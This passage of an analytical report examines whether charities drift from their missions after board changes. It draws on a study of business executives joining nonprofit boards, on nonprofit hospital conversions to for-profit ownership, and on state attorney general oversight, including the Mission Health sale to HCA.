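A fall in donations also makes it hard to judge a new board, because cuts made after a large loss would be weak evidence of what the leaders wanted. The breast cancer charity Susan G. Komen raised nearly $350 million in 2011 and $198 million in 2015, a drop of about 43%, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Wounded Warrior, Komen Show Similar Deep Donation Drops*. The charity went through a scandal and lost senior staff between those years.

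Money trouble can also precede a change of executive. Amanda Stewart and colleagues studied 998 American nonprofits and found that a charity was more likely to change its executive when its spending was shrinking, according to NC State's *Reduced Performance Triggers Turnover for Nonprofit Executives*. If its programmes shrink further under the new executive, the earlier decline may simply be continuing.

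A scandal can harm the people a charity serves without causing mission drift. The Fairmont-Marion County Food Pantry in West Virginia had to close for two months in 2009 after a director embezzled more than $50,000. *Fraud can scuttle nonprofits, but the bigger and older ones fare better*, published in The Conversation, reports that 1,200 people depended on the pantry.

### When a charity appoints its first business executive

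The most detailed evidence on what new directors change comes from charities that were not necessarily in crisis. In *Business Executives on Nonprofit Boards*, Wang and Elfenbein (2026) used the tax returns that US charities filed electronically for 2010 to 2021. They identified 5,442 charities that appointed a business executive to the board after at least two years without one and kept the executive into the following year. They compared these with similar charities that appointed a new director in the same year but never had a business executive on the board.

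This design is a matched comparison. Suppose a charity's annual contributions rise from $1.00 million to $1.20 million after it appoints an executive. They might have grown anyway, because the economy was strong or because any new director would have helped. A similar charity also starts at $1.00 million but appoints a retired teacher in the same year, and its contributions grow to $1.07 million. If the first charity would also have reached $1.07 million without the executive, then the executive raised its contributions by about 12% (1.20 ÷ 1.07 ≈ 1.12).

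Wang and Elfenbein used each charity's location, type of work, finances, staff, age and other characteristics to estimate its probability of appointing an executive. They then paired each charity that had appointed one with a charity that had a similar probability but had not. The paired charities had almost identical revenue before the appointment, typically around $900,000 a year. A regression then estimated the average gain across all the pairs, using logarithms to turn percentage changes into differences that one can average. In the invented example, the difference is ln(1.20) − ln(1.07) ≈ 0.115. The study's estimate for contributions was 0.116, a gain of about 12%.

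The table gives the main results. The five-year comparison runs from two years before the appointment to two years after it. The six-year comparison adds one earlier year, which leaves 3,250 charities with complete records. "No clear change" means the estimate was too close to zero, given its margin of error, to count as a difference.

| Outcome, relative to similar charities | Five-year comparison | Six-year comparison |
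|---|---|---|
| Contributions | +12% | +11% |
| Government grants | No clear change | No clear change |
| Revenue from services | +4% | No clear change |
| Total revenue | +10% | +9% |
| Spending on programmes | +4% | No clear change |
| Employees | +4% | +3% |
| Volunteers | +12% | +13% |
| Cash holdings | +9% | +12% |
| Average pay of the five best-paid employees | +5% | +4% |
| Programmes as a share of spending | No clear change | Slightly lower, on weak evidence |
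| Charities that revised their mission statement | +16.5 percentage points | +13.3 percentage points |
| Charities that started a new programme | +1.4 percentage points | +1.0 percentage point |

The charities grew, and top pay rose by about half as much as revenue, so they did not simply spend the new money on salaries. Wang and Elfenbein report a modest rise in overhead (spending on management and fundraising) in their summary, but the evidence for it is thin. In the five-year comparison, the share of spending that went to programmes fell by about 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. In the six-year comparison, it fell by about 0.6 points, from 84.6% to 84.0%, and the statistical evidence for that drop was weak.

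The share of spending can be misleading because it leaves out money that a charity doesn't spend. Revenue rose by 10%, but spending on programmes rose by only 4%. For a charity with revenue of $1 million and $800,000 in programme spending, that would mean $100,000 more in revenue but only $32,000 more for programmes. Much of the rest would go into savings, which fits the increase in cash. This calculation is rough, because smaller charities do not report programme spending separately. The savings may pay for programmes later or help the charity get through a bad year. But if the gap lasted for a decade, it would be a form of drift in spending that the usual overhead figures would not show.

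### Why the executive may not be the cause

A matched comparison can only account for differences recorded in the data. Suppose a charity is planning a large fundraising campaign, and an executive joins because the plans look exciting. The charity's revenue will rise, and the rise will appear in the study as a gain from the executive even if the campaign would have succeeded anyway. Wang and Elfenbein checked that the two groups had been growing at similar rates before the appointment. This makes it less likely that the charities that appointed executives were already pulling ahead, but it can't rule out the effect of plans that had not yet raised any money.

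According to their interviews with executives and charity founders, nominating committees often choose new directors from among existing donors and volunteers, and may waive their usual requirements for someone who promises to be a major donor. The founder of two educational nonprofits said fundraising was the main concern in choosing directors. Some of the 12% gain may therefore be gifts that the executives themselves agreed to make when they joined. If so, very rich executives should bring larger gains. The study found no clear sign of this, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule it out. For this reason, Wang and Elfenbein describe their results as changes in performance, not as the executives' impact.

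The study's definition of a business executive also makes the comparison less precise. It covers anyone in a commercial database of corporate careers who has held a position at a company or partnership, including a law firm. A lawyer or junior vice president may therefore count as an executive, while the owner of a local shop probably does not. The study also treats university presidents, generals and the heads of other nonprofits as ordinary directors, although they may manage much as business executives do. If they bring similar benefits, the study underestimates how much managerial experience matters.

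The findings may not apply to large hybrids either. Wang and Elfenbein excluded charities with more than $250 million in revenue, about half of which already had a business leader on the board in 2021. They also excluded hospitals, where business graduates have replaced doctors on some boards. They studied what happened when a first executive joined a settled board, whereas OpenAI recruited several executives to a nearly empty one.

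### How the mission statements changed

Wang and Elfenbein measured changes in mission by whether a charity had revised the mission statement on its tax return, how much the statement's meaning had changed, and whether the charity had started a new programme. Charities that appointed an executive were 16.5 percentage points more likely than similar charities to revise their statement within about two years. The change in wording was small on average. On a scale where 0 means no change in meaning, their statements moved about 0.034 further from the original than those of similar charities.

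That small average may reflect large changes at a minority of charities. Most of these charities had no more reason to revise their statements than the charities they were paired with. If all the extra change came from the 16.5% that would otherwise have left their statements alone, each of those statements changed by about 0.034 ÷ 0.165 ≈ 0.2, which would be a substantial rewrite. This is only one possibility, because the study doesn't report how the changes were distributed.

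Each additional executive on the board raised the likelihood of a revision by a further 2.4 percentage points. If this pattern continued, a board that gained four executives would be about 24 points more likely to revise its statement than one that gained none. A rebuilt board might behave quite differently, because directors who would have objected to a new statement may have left.

These results have a weakness that the financial ones do not. To make sure that an earlier change of direction had not led to the appointment, Wang and Elfenbein excluded every charity that had changed its mission statement or started a new programme in the years just before. This was sensible, but it left no earlier changes to compare between the two groups, so nobody can check whether the charities that appointed executives were already more inclined to rewrite their statements.

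Revenue was rising, so a shortage of money probably does not explain the revisions. This makes the study more useful than most for separating a new director's influence from financial pressure. But the revisions may still have had causes other than an executive's preferences. A growing charity may need a broader statement to cover its new work, and Grimes and colleagues argued that plentiful money can itself encourage leaders to change what an organisation does.

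The wording of a mission statement is a weak measure of a charity's mission. If a charity replaced "free legal advice for tenants" with "affordable legal advice for tenants", its statement would hardly change, but its poorest clients might no longer be able to use the service. A charity could also rewrite its whole statement in plainer English without changing its work. The new programmes are closer to what a charity does, and the difference there was only 1.4 percentage points. But a count of new programmes doesn't show whom they serve or what the charity gave up to run them.

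Donors did not seem to mind the changes. Among the charities that appointed an executive, contributions grew about 14% more at those that revised their mission statement than at those that did not. But contributions grew no faster in the years when a charity revised its statement, so the revisions probably did not cause the growth. Successful charities may simply revise their statements more often.

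In Wang and Elfenbein's model of giving, donations can rise even as a charity's mission drifts, so rising donations cannot show that the mission is intact. A donor values the effect of each dollar at θ − κΔ, where θ is the good the donor believes a dollar does, Δ is the distance between the charity's mission and the one the donor would prefer, and κ is how much the donor minds that distance. Suppose a donor agrees completely with a charity's mission and puts θ at 1.0. A new board then makes the charity look better run, which raises θ to 1.3, but also moves the mission, which lowers the value of each dollar by κΔ = 0.2. Each dollar is now worth 1.3 − 0.2 = 1.1 to the donor, who gives more than before despite preferring the old mission. Other people may start giving because the new mission is closer to the one they prefer. The model leaves out the people the charity used to serve, because they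 give nothing.

### Missions after a crisis

None of these studies follows a charity's mission after most of its board is replaced in a crisis. Research on companies tracks directors and their independence, and research on charity scandals mostly tracks thefts and donations. Wang and Elfenbein do track missions, but they did not select charities that had been through a crisis, and they studied the arrival of one kind of director rather than the departure of a whole board.

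Researchers could fill much of this gap with public records. Form 990 lists a charity's directors, its mission and any significant theft. Among the charities that Harris and colleagues identified, researchers could compare those that replaced most of their directors with those that kept them, looking at their missions and programmes over the following five or ten years. The two groups would need to have lost similar shares of their donations. Such charities may be scarce, because those with the worst scandals probably lose both donors and directors.

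Random assignment would deal with that problem. Wang and Elfenbein cite a related randomised programme among nonprofit healthcare providers in the Democratic Republic of Congo, in which stronger governance improved both efficiency and measured social impact. But the programme did not involve replacing boards after a scandal, and no researcher could ethically arrange that.

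## What happened when nonprofit hospitals became for-profit

Researchers know far more about charities that changed owners than about charities that rebuilt their boards, and most of the evidence on ownership changes comes from hospitals. Hundreds of American nonprofit hospitals have become for-profit since 1990, usually because a for-profit chain took them over. Economists call this change a conversion. The chain is allowed to pay out profits, which the charity was not, and it often brings new managers and money. Hospitals report what they spend, whom they treat and how many patients die, so researchers can look for mission drift in the people served as well as in the accounts.

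Few hospitals convert while they are doing well financially. *Hospital Ownership Conversions* (Sloan, 2002) describes case studies of 16 hospitals that changed ownership in the 1990s. All but one were short of money or expected to be, and hardly any wanted a new mission.

The effects of a conversion are hard to measure because a hospital that is losing money may cut free care whoever owns it. A researcher who compares the years before and after a sale may therefore blame the buyer for cuts that were already coming. A buyer with money can also keep services open that the charity could no longer afford, which would hide any harm caused by the buyer's interest in profit. Some of the converted hospitals would otherwise have closed, and an uninsured patient is better off with a hospital that gives a little less free care than with no hospital. The number of community hospitals in the United States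 fell from 5,830 in 1980 to 4,956 in 1999.

### Before and after the sale

The clearest sign of drift in the early studies is a fall in uncompensated care, which is charity care plus the bills that patients never pay. Kenneth Thorpe and co-authors studied conversions using confidential revenue data for 1991 to 1997. According to Sloan's review, they found that private nonprofit hospitals that became for-profit cut uncompensated care from 5.3% to 4.7% of expenses, a drop of about a ninth, or about $400,000 per hospital. Public hospitals that converted cut it from 5.2% to 2.7%, a drop of about half, or about $800,000 per hospital.

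Thorpe and his co-authors compared each hospital with itself over time. This rules out lasting differences between hospitals, such as a poor neighbourhood, as the cause of the result, but it doesn't rule out a decline that began before the sale. They found little change in the number of patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

Quality of care may fall at first and then partly recover. Gabriel Picone and co-authors followed patients on Medicare, which mainly insures people over 65, from 1984 to 1995. One to two years after a hospital became for-profit, its patients were markedly more likely to die within a year of admission, and the hospital had fewer staff. After three years or more, the increase in deaths was much smaller. Frank Sloan, one of the co-authors, thinks the new owners may have seen the harm from their staff cuts and started hiring again.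 Hospitals that converted from for-profit to nonprofit or public ownership showed no similar rise in deaths.

In his own analysis, Sloan tested whether for-profit ownership changes hospitals by comparing conversions in both directions. If for-profit ownership causes a change, giving it up should cause the opposite change. If the same change follows both kinds of conversion, the cause is more likely the upheaval of changing owners or something else the two groups share. He examined hospital records from 1988 to 1996 for older patients with five common conditions. The records covered 49 public or nonprofit hospitals that became for-profit and 32 for-profit hospitals that became public or nonprofit.

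Very long stays fell from 1.7% to 1.2% of cases at hospitals that became for-profit, and rose from 2.6% to 5.1% at hospitals that stopped being for-profit. Medicare pays a fixed sum for each case, so a shorter stay saves the hospital money. The result for pneumonia was weaker. The share of patients who developed it as a complication rose from 3.8% to 5.0% after conversions to for-profit ownership and held steady at comparison hospitals, but it barely changed after conversions in the other direction, from 4.5% to 4.4%. Sloan found no effect on deaths in hospital after adjusting for differences between patients and between hospitals.

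In a sample of births, the share of women without private insurance rose by about 22 percentage points at hospitals that turned for-profit. It rose by almost the same amount at hospitals that converted the other way, so for-profit ownership cannot explain the increase.

Some of these changes may reflect which hospitals were in the sample. Only 35 of the 49 hospitals that became for-profit appear in the records after they converted. Average income in the areas around the converting hospitals fell from about $29,700 before conversion to $24,300 after, and the share of white patients fell from 88% to 75%. Conversion is unlikely to have made the surrounding areas that much poorer, so the before and after figures probably describe partly different hospitals.

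Conversions also seem to have changed how hospitals billed. Medicare pays more for lung infections that a hospital records as the most serious kind. Silverman and Skinner, whose work Sloan reviews, found that between 1989 and 1996 the share of cases in the most expensive category rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed nonprofit, 23 at those that stayed for-profit, and 37 at nonprofits that converted. Nonprofit hospitals were also more likely to bill this way if they had more for-profit competitors, which suggests that a nonprofit can adopt its competitors' practices without a change of owner or board.

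Karen Joynt and colleagues found the most reassuring results when they compared 237 hospitals that converted in the 2000s with similar hospitals that did not. Most of the converted hospitals were small or medium-sized southern hospitals that had been struggling financially, according to the managed care journal AJMC. Their finances improved more after conversion than those of the comparison group. Death rates among Medicare patients and the proportion of patients on Medicaid did not change relative to that group. Both groups improved by about 6% on measures of whether patients received the recommended treatment. Joynt and her colleagues found no support for the argument, often made by for-profit chains, that the chains' money will lead to better care.

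### Using state laws to isolate the effect of ownership

All these researchers had trouble isolating the effects of conversion, because whatever led hospitals or their trustees to convert may also have changed the hospitals' services. Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024), in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, tried to get around this by using state laws. Many states made conversions harder from the late 1990s, for example by requiring the attorney general's approval. Because no single hospital decides its state's law, the law can serve as an instrumental variable, an outside influence on whether hospitals convert that researchers use to separate the effects of conversion from the reasons for it.

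Suppose that 10% of hospitals convert in states without an approval law, but only 6% do in similar states that have one. Hospitals spend an average of $40,000 per bed on emergency care in the states without the law and $40,400 in the states with it. If the law affects emergency care only by preventing conversions, then the 4% of hospitals it kept from converting must account for the whole $400 gap. Each conversion would therefore cut emergency spending by $400 ÷ 0.04 = $10,000 per bed. Because this calculation compares states with and without the law, rather than hospitals that did and did not convert, it isn't biased by the fact that the hospitals that converted were losing money.

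Herpfer and colleagues followed 5,064 hospitals that were not for-profit in 1991, of which 509 became for-profit by 2019. They counted government hospitals as nonprofit, and about a quarter of the hospitals that converted were public. They scored each state from 0 to 3, with one point each for requiring the attorney general's approval, another agency's approval, and a certificate of need, which is a permit for major changes in health facilities. The scores changed 29 times, in 27 states. They estimated that each extra point lowered the share of hospitals that were for-profit by about 1.2 percentage points, a large effect given that for-profit hospitals made up only about 5% of their data.

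The table gives the main results. The instrumental estimates show the effect of raising a hospital's likelihood of being for-profit by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely that likelihood varies. The plain regressions compare hospitals before and after conversion without using the laws.

| Outcome per hospital bed | Average | Instrumental estimate | Plain regression |
|---|---|---|---|
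| Emergency room spending | $40,000 | −$55,000 | −$8,000 |
| Days of care for Medicaid patients | 21 | −11.6 | No clear change |
| Surgical intensive care beds | 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.003, on weak evidence |
| Facility expenses | $630,000 | −$872,000 | −$120,000 |
| Payroll | $260,000 | −$370,000 | −$61,000 |

According to the instrumental-variable estimates, for-profit hospitals provided less emergency care and treated fewer Medicaid patients, for whom hospitals received about 87 cents for each dollar they spent on care in 2017. They added intensive care beds for surgery, which is profitable, and cut other intensive care beds. They were also less likely to employ social workers, who bring in no revenue.

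Patients were slightly less satisfied after a conversion. The share who gave the top rating for the help they received fell by 1.3 percentage points, from an average of about 66%, and the share who would definitely recommend the hospital fell by 1.1 points, from about 70%. These figures come from plain regressions because the survey covered too few years for the instrumental-variable method.

Some of the burden appears to have moved to other charities. When a hospital became for-profit, nearby nonprofit hospitals spent about $2,000 more per bed on emergency care (roughly 5% of the average). Their emergency visits rose by about 2%, though the evidence for this is weak. American hospitals have to treat anyone who comes to the emergency room, but Herpfer told the Darden School of Business, where he teaches, that no rule requires them to do it quickly. Patients who get tired of waiting go elsewhere.

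### Why the instrumental estimates cannot be right

A one-standard-deviation increase in for-profit status is estimated to cut emergency spending by $55,000 per bed, which is more than the average hospital spends. The discrepancy is larger for a full conversion. About 4.9% of the yearly records come from for-profit hospitals, so the standard deviation is √(0.049 × 0.951) ≈ 0.216, and a conversion is a change of 1 ÷ 0.216 ≈ 4.6 standard deviations. The estimate therefore implies that a conversion cuts emergency spending by 4.6 × $55,000, or about $250,000 per bed. For Medicaid patients, the implied fall is more than 50 days of care per bed, from an average of 21.

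Herpfer and colleagues suggest that the effect on emergency care looks so large because it describes only the hospitals whose conversion depended on the law, which were probably in serious financial trouble. But the hospitals that converted spent only about $30,000 per bed, and they could not have cut more than that.

Each extra legal hurdle was associated with about $3,000 more emergency spending per bed, but it prevented only about 1.2 conversions per 100 hospitals. Even if each of those conversions would have shut an emergency room completely, preventing them would have raised average spending by only 0.012 × $40,000 = $480 per bed. Most of the $3,000 must have come from something else, possibly chance or some other difference between the states that passed these laws and those that did not.

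Herpfer and colleagues study thousands of hospitals but only 29 changes of law, because each law applies to every hospital in a state at the same time. When they allow for this, the results for Medicaid patients and surgical beds could easily be due to chance, although they describe their findings as robust. The evidence on emergency care also weakens, while the falls in facility expenses and payroll hold up better. The increase in surgical beds disappears when they leave out states where they found lobbying around the time the laws passed. When they control for milder rules, such as public hearings, the Medicaid estimate shrinks by more than half and is no longer clearly different from zero.

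They also checked whether the laws affected hospitals in other ways. The laws did not predict conversions from for-profit to nonprofit ownership, hospital mergers in general, or the level of local competition. Governors of both parties signed them, and earlier conversions barely predicted which states would pass them.

In *Control Without Ownership*, Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025) give two reasons for doubt. First, many of the laws of the late 1990s reportedly followed recent takeovers, and sales may fall after a wave of them even without a new law. Second, they find that financially weak nonprofit hospitals are more likely to close in states that require approval. When a hospital closes, its emergency patients go to the remaining hospitals, which then spend more on emergency care even if no hospital has changed ownership. This effect is probably small, because closures overall did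 not clearly increase in those states.

The plain regressions give more believable figures. Conversion was associated with a drop of about a fifth in emergency spending per bed and no clear change in Medicaid care, which agrees with Thorpe and Joynt. But these regressions don't solve the problem that the laws were supposed to solve, so some of the drop may be due to the financial trouble that led to the sale.

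### Tax exemption as a form of governance

Herpfer and colleagues also ask why nonprofit hospitals provide unprofitable care at all, when nobody owns them and their boards are often weak. They attribute it to the tax code. A charitable hospital pays no tax on its surplus or property, and it can borrow cheaply through tax-exempt bonds. In return, the Internal Revenue Service expects it to run an emergency room open to everyone and treat patients on public insurance. The hospital should also draw its board from the community, have an open policy on which doctors may practise there, and spend its surplus on care, facilities, training and research. The instrumental estimates show hospitals cutting two of these activities, emergency care and the treatment of Medicaid patients, once they no longer need the exemption. On this view, the threat of losing the exemption partly substitutes for the oversight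 that shareholders or a watchful board would provide in a company.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence does not isolate the effect of the tax code, because a conversion removes the tax conditions and brings in profit-seeking owners at the same time. Either change could lead to a smaller emergency room. A better test would follow hospitals that lost their exemption but remained charities. St. David's, a Texas health system, came close to being such a case before a jury restored its exemption.

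Herpfer told the Darden School of Business that "the whole thing looks like a wash," meaning that the public gets about as much from nonprofit hospitals as it gives them in tax breaks and grants. This claim rests mainly on the finding that conversions did not clearly change hospitals' profits. The reasoning is that if for-profit owners cut unprofitable care and still made no more money, the lost tax breaks and donations must have cancelled out the savings. But the profit estimate is too imprecise to show this. Given its margin of error, a conversion could have raised annual profit from patient care by over $200,000 per bed or lowered it by over $400,000, when average revenue was about $640,000 per bed.

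Even so, the conditions of a hospital's tax exemption limit what a new board can change. Directors can vote for a new strategy or mission statement, but the conditions apply for as long as the hospital keeps its exemption. Other charities have less of this protection. The tax agency requires their activities to serve their mission and bars them from enriching private individuals, but it does not give most of them a list of services to provide. A new board may therefore reinterpret the mission and serve different people while still satisfying the agency.

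### When control changes but the hospital stays a charity

A nonprofit hospital can also join another nonprofit, which gives the acquirer's board control but creates no owner who receives profits. These takeovers are more common than conversions and come closer to isolating the effect of new leaders. In a study revised in January 2026, Lewellen and colleagues examined about 3,200 nonprofit and 1,100 for-profit hospitals from 2001 to 2018.

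Lewellen and her co-authors first compared the boards of 21 large nonprofit hospital systems with those of 14 for-profit chains. The nonprofit boards averaged 19.8 directors, compared with 9.0 at the for-profit chains. The median outside director of a for-profit chain earned about $270,000 a year and held $594,000 of its shares, while nonprofit directors were usually unpaid. Only 25% of the nonprofits' outside directors had worked in hospitals, compared with 47% at the for-profit chains. They conclude that nonprofit boards may be less able to supervise managers, but acknowledge that a charity may need a large board to raise money and represent different groups.

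Takeovers rarely discipline a nonprofit hospital that neglects its mission. In one study, hospital systems acquired 4.8% of for-profit hospitals each year, and the rate for similar nonprofits was about 2 percentage points lower. Nonprofits with poor finances were more likely to be taken over, but those that provided poor care or little charity care were not. State approval laws explain more than half of the gap in takeover rates. These laws therefore help keep nonprofit hospitals independent, but they also protect the jobs of the people who run them.

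Many insiders left when a hospital was taken over. In the takeover year and the two years after it, the chief executive was about 10 percentage points more likely to leave than the usual 12% a year. Boards changed less, with an extra 5.5% of directors leaving in the takeover year on top of the usual 13%. A typical nonprofit hospital board has 14 or 15 members, so it would lose between two and three directors that year instead of about two. Departures stayed high for two more years, but boards still turned over gradually.

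Charity care did not change after takeovers of nonprofit hospitals, most of which joined other nonprofits. But Lewellen and colleagues report that both quality and spending on Medicaid patients fell at nonprofits that became for-profit. This is the best evidence from hospitals for separating the effects of new leaders from those of new owners. It suggests that a change of leaders does not usually weaken a hospital's charitable work as long as the hospital remains a charity. However, the comparison follows hospitals before and after changes that they or their buyers chose, so the two groups may have differed from the start. It also offers little evidence about acquirers with no charitable tradition, because most of the new leaders came from organisations with similar missions.

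For-profit owners seem to want different directors. In a small set of hospitals with data on their boards, Herpfer and colleagues found that conversion made a board about 38 percentage points less likely to include a doctor and 27 points more likely to include someone with a business or law degree. They describe this as replacing doctors with MBAs, although the measure also includes lawyers and shows only whether a board has at least one such person. The pattern may not be universal, since an earlier study by Mark Duggan, which Sloan cites, found many doctors on the boards of for-profit hospitals.

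People who lose a seat on the board can still have influence. Sloan describes a comparison of the 16 hospitals in the case studies with 22 similar hospitals that had not changed ownership. Three to six years after the change, doctors and nurses had more say in decisions at the hospitals that had changed ownership. The new owners may have offered them more say to overcome their resistance. This would help doctors defend the quality of care, but it would do less for uninsured people who never become patients.

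### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because studies measured different outcomes. Medicaid pays hospitals less than the average cost of care, but a hospital with empty beds may still gain from a Medicaid patient if the fees cover the extra cost of treatment. The hospitals that became for-profit in Sloan's sample had filled fewer than 60% of their beds. A hospital gains nothing from a patient who cannot pay, so uncompensated care can fall while Medicaid care holds steady, as Thorpe and his co-authors found. Data on Medicaid patients alone would not show this kind of drift.

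Results also depend on how long a study follows hospitals after the sale. Picone and his colleagues found the greatest harm in the first two years, so a study that averaged over a longer period would find less. Charity care could instead decline later, because sale contracts often require the buyer to keep certain services for some years. A study that ends before the contract does could miss that decline. In three sales of teaching hospitals that Sloan describes, the contracts set aside resources for teaching and charity care, and teaching did not suffer. All three hospitals were doing well financially at the time, so the buyers had not yet had to choose between profit and these commitments.

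The effect also depends on who owned the hospital before. *The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) identified 258 cases between 2000 and 2018 in which public hospitals passed to private operators, and found that the new operators raised profitability enough for the hospitals to make a modest surplus. Duggan's earlier work on California suggests why privatisation may bring a larger change than the sale of a private nonprofit. When the state began paying hospitals more to treat poor patients, both nonprofit and for-profit private hospitals took on more of them. Public hospitals had less reason to, because local governments cut their subsidies as the new money arrived. The nonprofits already responded to money much as for-profit hospitals did, so their behaviour had less room to change. This fits Thorpe's finding that uncompensated care fell far more at public hospitals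 than at private nonprofits.

The effect of a conversion also depends on whether the new owners can raise prices. Leemore Dafny studied Blue Cross and Blue Shield health insurers that became for-profit in 11 states and found that premiums rose where the converting insurer had a large market share. New owners may use power over prices that a charity had chosen not to use. A struggling hospital with strong competitors lacks that power, which may be one reason some hospital studies find little change.

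Many conversions also bring a hospital into a chain. Of the converted hospitals that Herpfer and colleagues studied, 57% were standalone before conversion and 17% were afterwards. In the 16 case studies that Sloan reviews, joining a larger system affected how hospitals made decisions more than the type of owner did. Researchers who attribute every change to the profit motive may partly be measuring the loss of local control, which can happen just as easily when one nonprofit absorbs another.

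### From new owners to new boards

Converting a nonprofit hospital to for-profit status ends the rule against paying out profits, removes the tax exemption and gives its directors a duty to shareholders. A charity that rebuilds its board after a crisis keeps the rule, the exemption and its legal purpose. If these restraints limit mission drift, hospitals that convert should drift more than charities that only replace their directors.

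Even with all those restraints gone, private nonprofit hospitals drifted only modestly, by the more credible estimates. They cut their uncompensated care by about a ninth, and Joynt and her colleagues found no rise in deaths. But the buyers had usually signed contracts to keep services running, and in many states an official had to approve the sale. A rebuilt board has no contract requiring it to keep serving the same people, and nobody has to approve its budget.

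Converted hospitals also face different financial pressure from charities that rebuild their boards. In the case studies that Sloan reviews, finances improved at all but one of the hospitals after the change of ownership. If a hospital cuts free care while its finances are improving, the new owners' aims explain the cut better than a shortage of money does. A charity that rebuilds its board while its business still needs money has kept its purpose but remains under financial pressure. Conversions are therefore better evidence of how owners' aims cause drift than of how financial pressure does.

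Hospital studies can also overstate the loss to charity, because they measure what the hospital does and leave out how the sale proceeds are used. When a for-profit chain bought the Wesley Medical Center in Wichita, Kansas, in 1985, the proceeds paid for two foundations. Such grantmaking charities, called conversion foundations, can keep serving the original purpose after the hospital has stopped. How much they can do depends on the sale price. In a study of hospital sales since the early 1980s, Conover and Sloan found that buyers who converted hospitals to for-profit ownership earned returns that averaged well above their cost of capital. The study could adjust only roughly for promises the buyers made as part of the sale, but the result suggests that some charities sold too cheaply. An inexperienced board that is short of money is less able to hold out for a better price.

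## How state attorneys general protect charitable purposes

If a charity's board accepts too low a price for its business, or sells to a buyer who will stop serving its poorest clients, the state attorney general is usually responsible for intervening. Two large hospital sales, one in Massachusetts and one in North Carolina, took place long enough ago to test whether the conditions an attorney general attaches to a sale can protect a charitable purpose after the charity gives up the hospital.

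### What attorneys general can do

American attorneys general inherited this role from English law, under which the Crown's attorney defended charitable gifts. A modern attorney general can demand a charity's records, sue to recover misspent money, and ask a judge to block a sale or remove directors.

Removing directors is the most drastic of these powers, but it does little against mission drift. A judge has to order it, usually on proof of dishonesty or serious neglect, and a director who sincerely prefers growth to free care is guilty of neither. Courts are cautious even when there has been misconduct. New York's attorney general sued the National Rifle Association in 2020 and asked the judge to dissolve it, but he refused. In 2024 he barred its former leader, Wayne LaPierre, from paid work there for ten years but declined to appoint a monitor. Directors may also leave by agreement to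 avoid a lawsuit, as some did at the Hershey Trust.

Attorneys general have more influence when a charity wants to sell its main business, because many states require the charity to notify the attorney general first. If no statute covers the sale, an attorney general can ask a court to apply *cy pres*, a doctrine that lets a judge redirect charitable property to a similar purpose when the original one has become impossible or impractical.

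Consumer Reports' *Nonprofit Conversion*, a guide for community groups, describes a thorough review. The charity would have to show that it can no longer achieve its original purpose. Independent experts would value the business, and its full market value would remain in charitable use. The regulator would hold a public hearing and ask whether unprofitable services would survive. The people running the foundation that receives the money would have no ties to the buyer or the old charity.

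An independent valuation matters because the directors are handling money that isn't theirs. Suppose a board sells a $500 million hospital for $400 million. Patients may notice no difference, but a foundation funded by the sale that spends 5% of its assets each year would have $5 million less to give away annually.

Reviews often fall short of this standard. Consumer Reports calls regulators' involvement "patchwork", especially in states without a conversion law. When a for-profit company bought the Health Insurance Plan of New Jersey, the attorney general took part in the approval, but the public learned of the deal only after it was complete, and community groups had to go to court to see the documents. Other officials can be tougher, as when the insurance commissioners of Washington and Alaska rejected a plan by the health insurer Premera Blue Cross to become for-profit.

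A regulator with doubts about a sale can also negotiate its terms. The buyer promises to keep certain services or invest a certain sum, and an independent monitor checks whether it does. Such conditions can also apply to mergers between charities. *Sanford-North Memorial deal closes after systems ink oversight agreement* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that two Midwestern hospital systems accepted ten years of state oversight and promised $600 million in investments. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also attached conditions to OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

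### One review from notice to decision

Mission Health was a nonprofit system of six hospitals in western North Carolina, with its main hospital in Asheville. In 2018 its board decided to sell to HCA Healthcare, a for-profit chain based in Nashville, for about $1.5 billion. The N.C. Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026), a ruling in a later lawsuit over the sale, reproduces much of the negotiation.

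Mission's chief executive, Ronald Paulus, told HCA that his board cared about two things: the size of the foundation that the sale would create, and keeping Mission Hospital's current services for at least ten years. These aims compete because a buyer that promises to keep unprofitable services normally pays less. Paulus wanted the contract to describe the services in general terms, but HCA insisted on a literal list. He gave way, writing that he trusted HCA to continue the obvious services that the list left out.

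The two sides signed on 30 August 2018, and Mission notified the attorney general, Josh Stein, in a letter dated 1 September. North Carolina law requires a charity to give 30 days' notice before disposing of most of its property, unless the disposal is part of its usual activities. The attorney general can delay the sale for another 30 days. Stein's review took four and a half months, well beyond those 60 days.

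According to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Sues HCA* (2023), state law allowed only a limited review, and Stein found that HCA was paying a fair market price. He negotiated changes to the contract. The department's *Attorney General Josh Stein Works for Quality Health Care* lists longer commitments from HCA, new facilities, changes to the membership of the foundation's board and an independent monitor. Stein also gained the right to enforce the contract himself.

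According to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Timeline of Attorney General Josh Stein’s Oversight of HCA Healthcare* (2023), Stein extended the end date of HCA's promise to keep services from 2024 to 2029. The extension must have applied to the smaller hospitals, because the court found that the review did not change Mission Hospital's services clause, which already ran for ten years.

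The clause said that HCA "shall not discontinue the provision of" the listed services but did not define "discontinue". During the review, Jennifer Harrod, a lawyer on Stein's team, told colleagues that Mission's board thought HCA had agreed to maintain services at current levels. "That's not what the APA says," she wrote, referring to the asset purchase agreement. The state now argues that she meant only that the contract did not protect services missing from the list. Either way, the office had noticed that the charity and the buyer understood the deal differently, but the wording did not change.

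Stein issued a letter of non-objection on 16 January 2019, and the sale closed at the end of the month. Mission Health changed its name and began winding up, so the charity that had obtained HCA's promises would no longer exist to enforce them.

### The foundation that receives the money

The proceeds of such a sale remain charitable property. They usually go to a conversion foundation, which invests the money and makes grants, often for health in the same region. Mission's proceeds went to the Dogwood Health Trust.

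In *Health Legacy Foundations*, Niggel and Brandon (2014) counted 306 such foundations in the United States, with assets of about $26 billion in 2010, or roughly $86 million each on average. Their sizes vary greatly. The California Endowment, created through the 1996 conversion of Blue Cross of California, has held more than $3 billion.

The stated purpose usually survives in a broader form, as when a foundation that promotes health replaces a charity founded to run a hospital. The new foundation can pay for housing or addiction treatment, which may do more for poor people's health than another hospital wing. But it serves different people, and it doesn't control the hospital, so it cannot keep a maternity ward open or stop the hospital from suing patients over unpaid bills.

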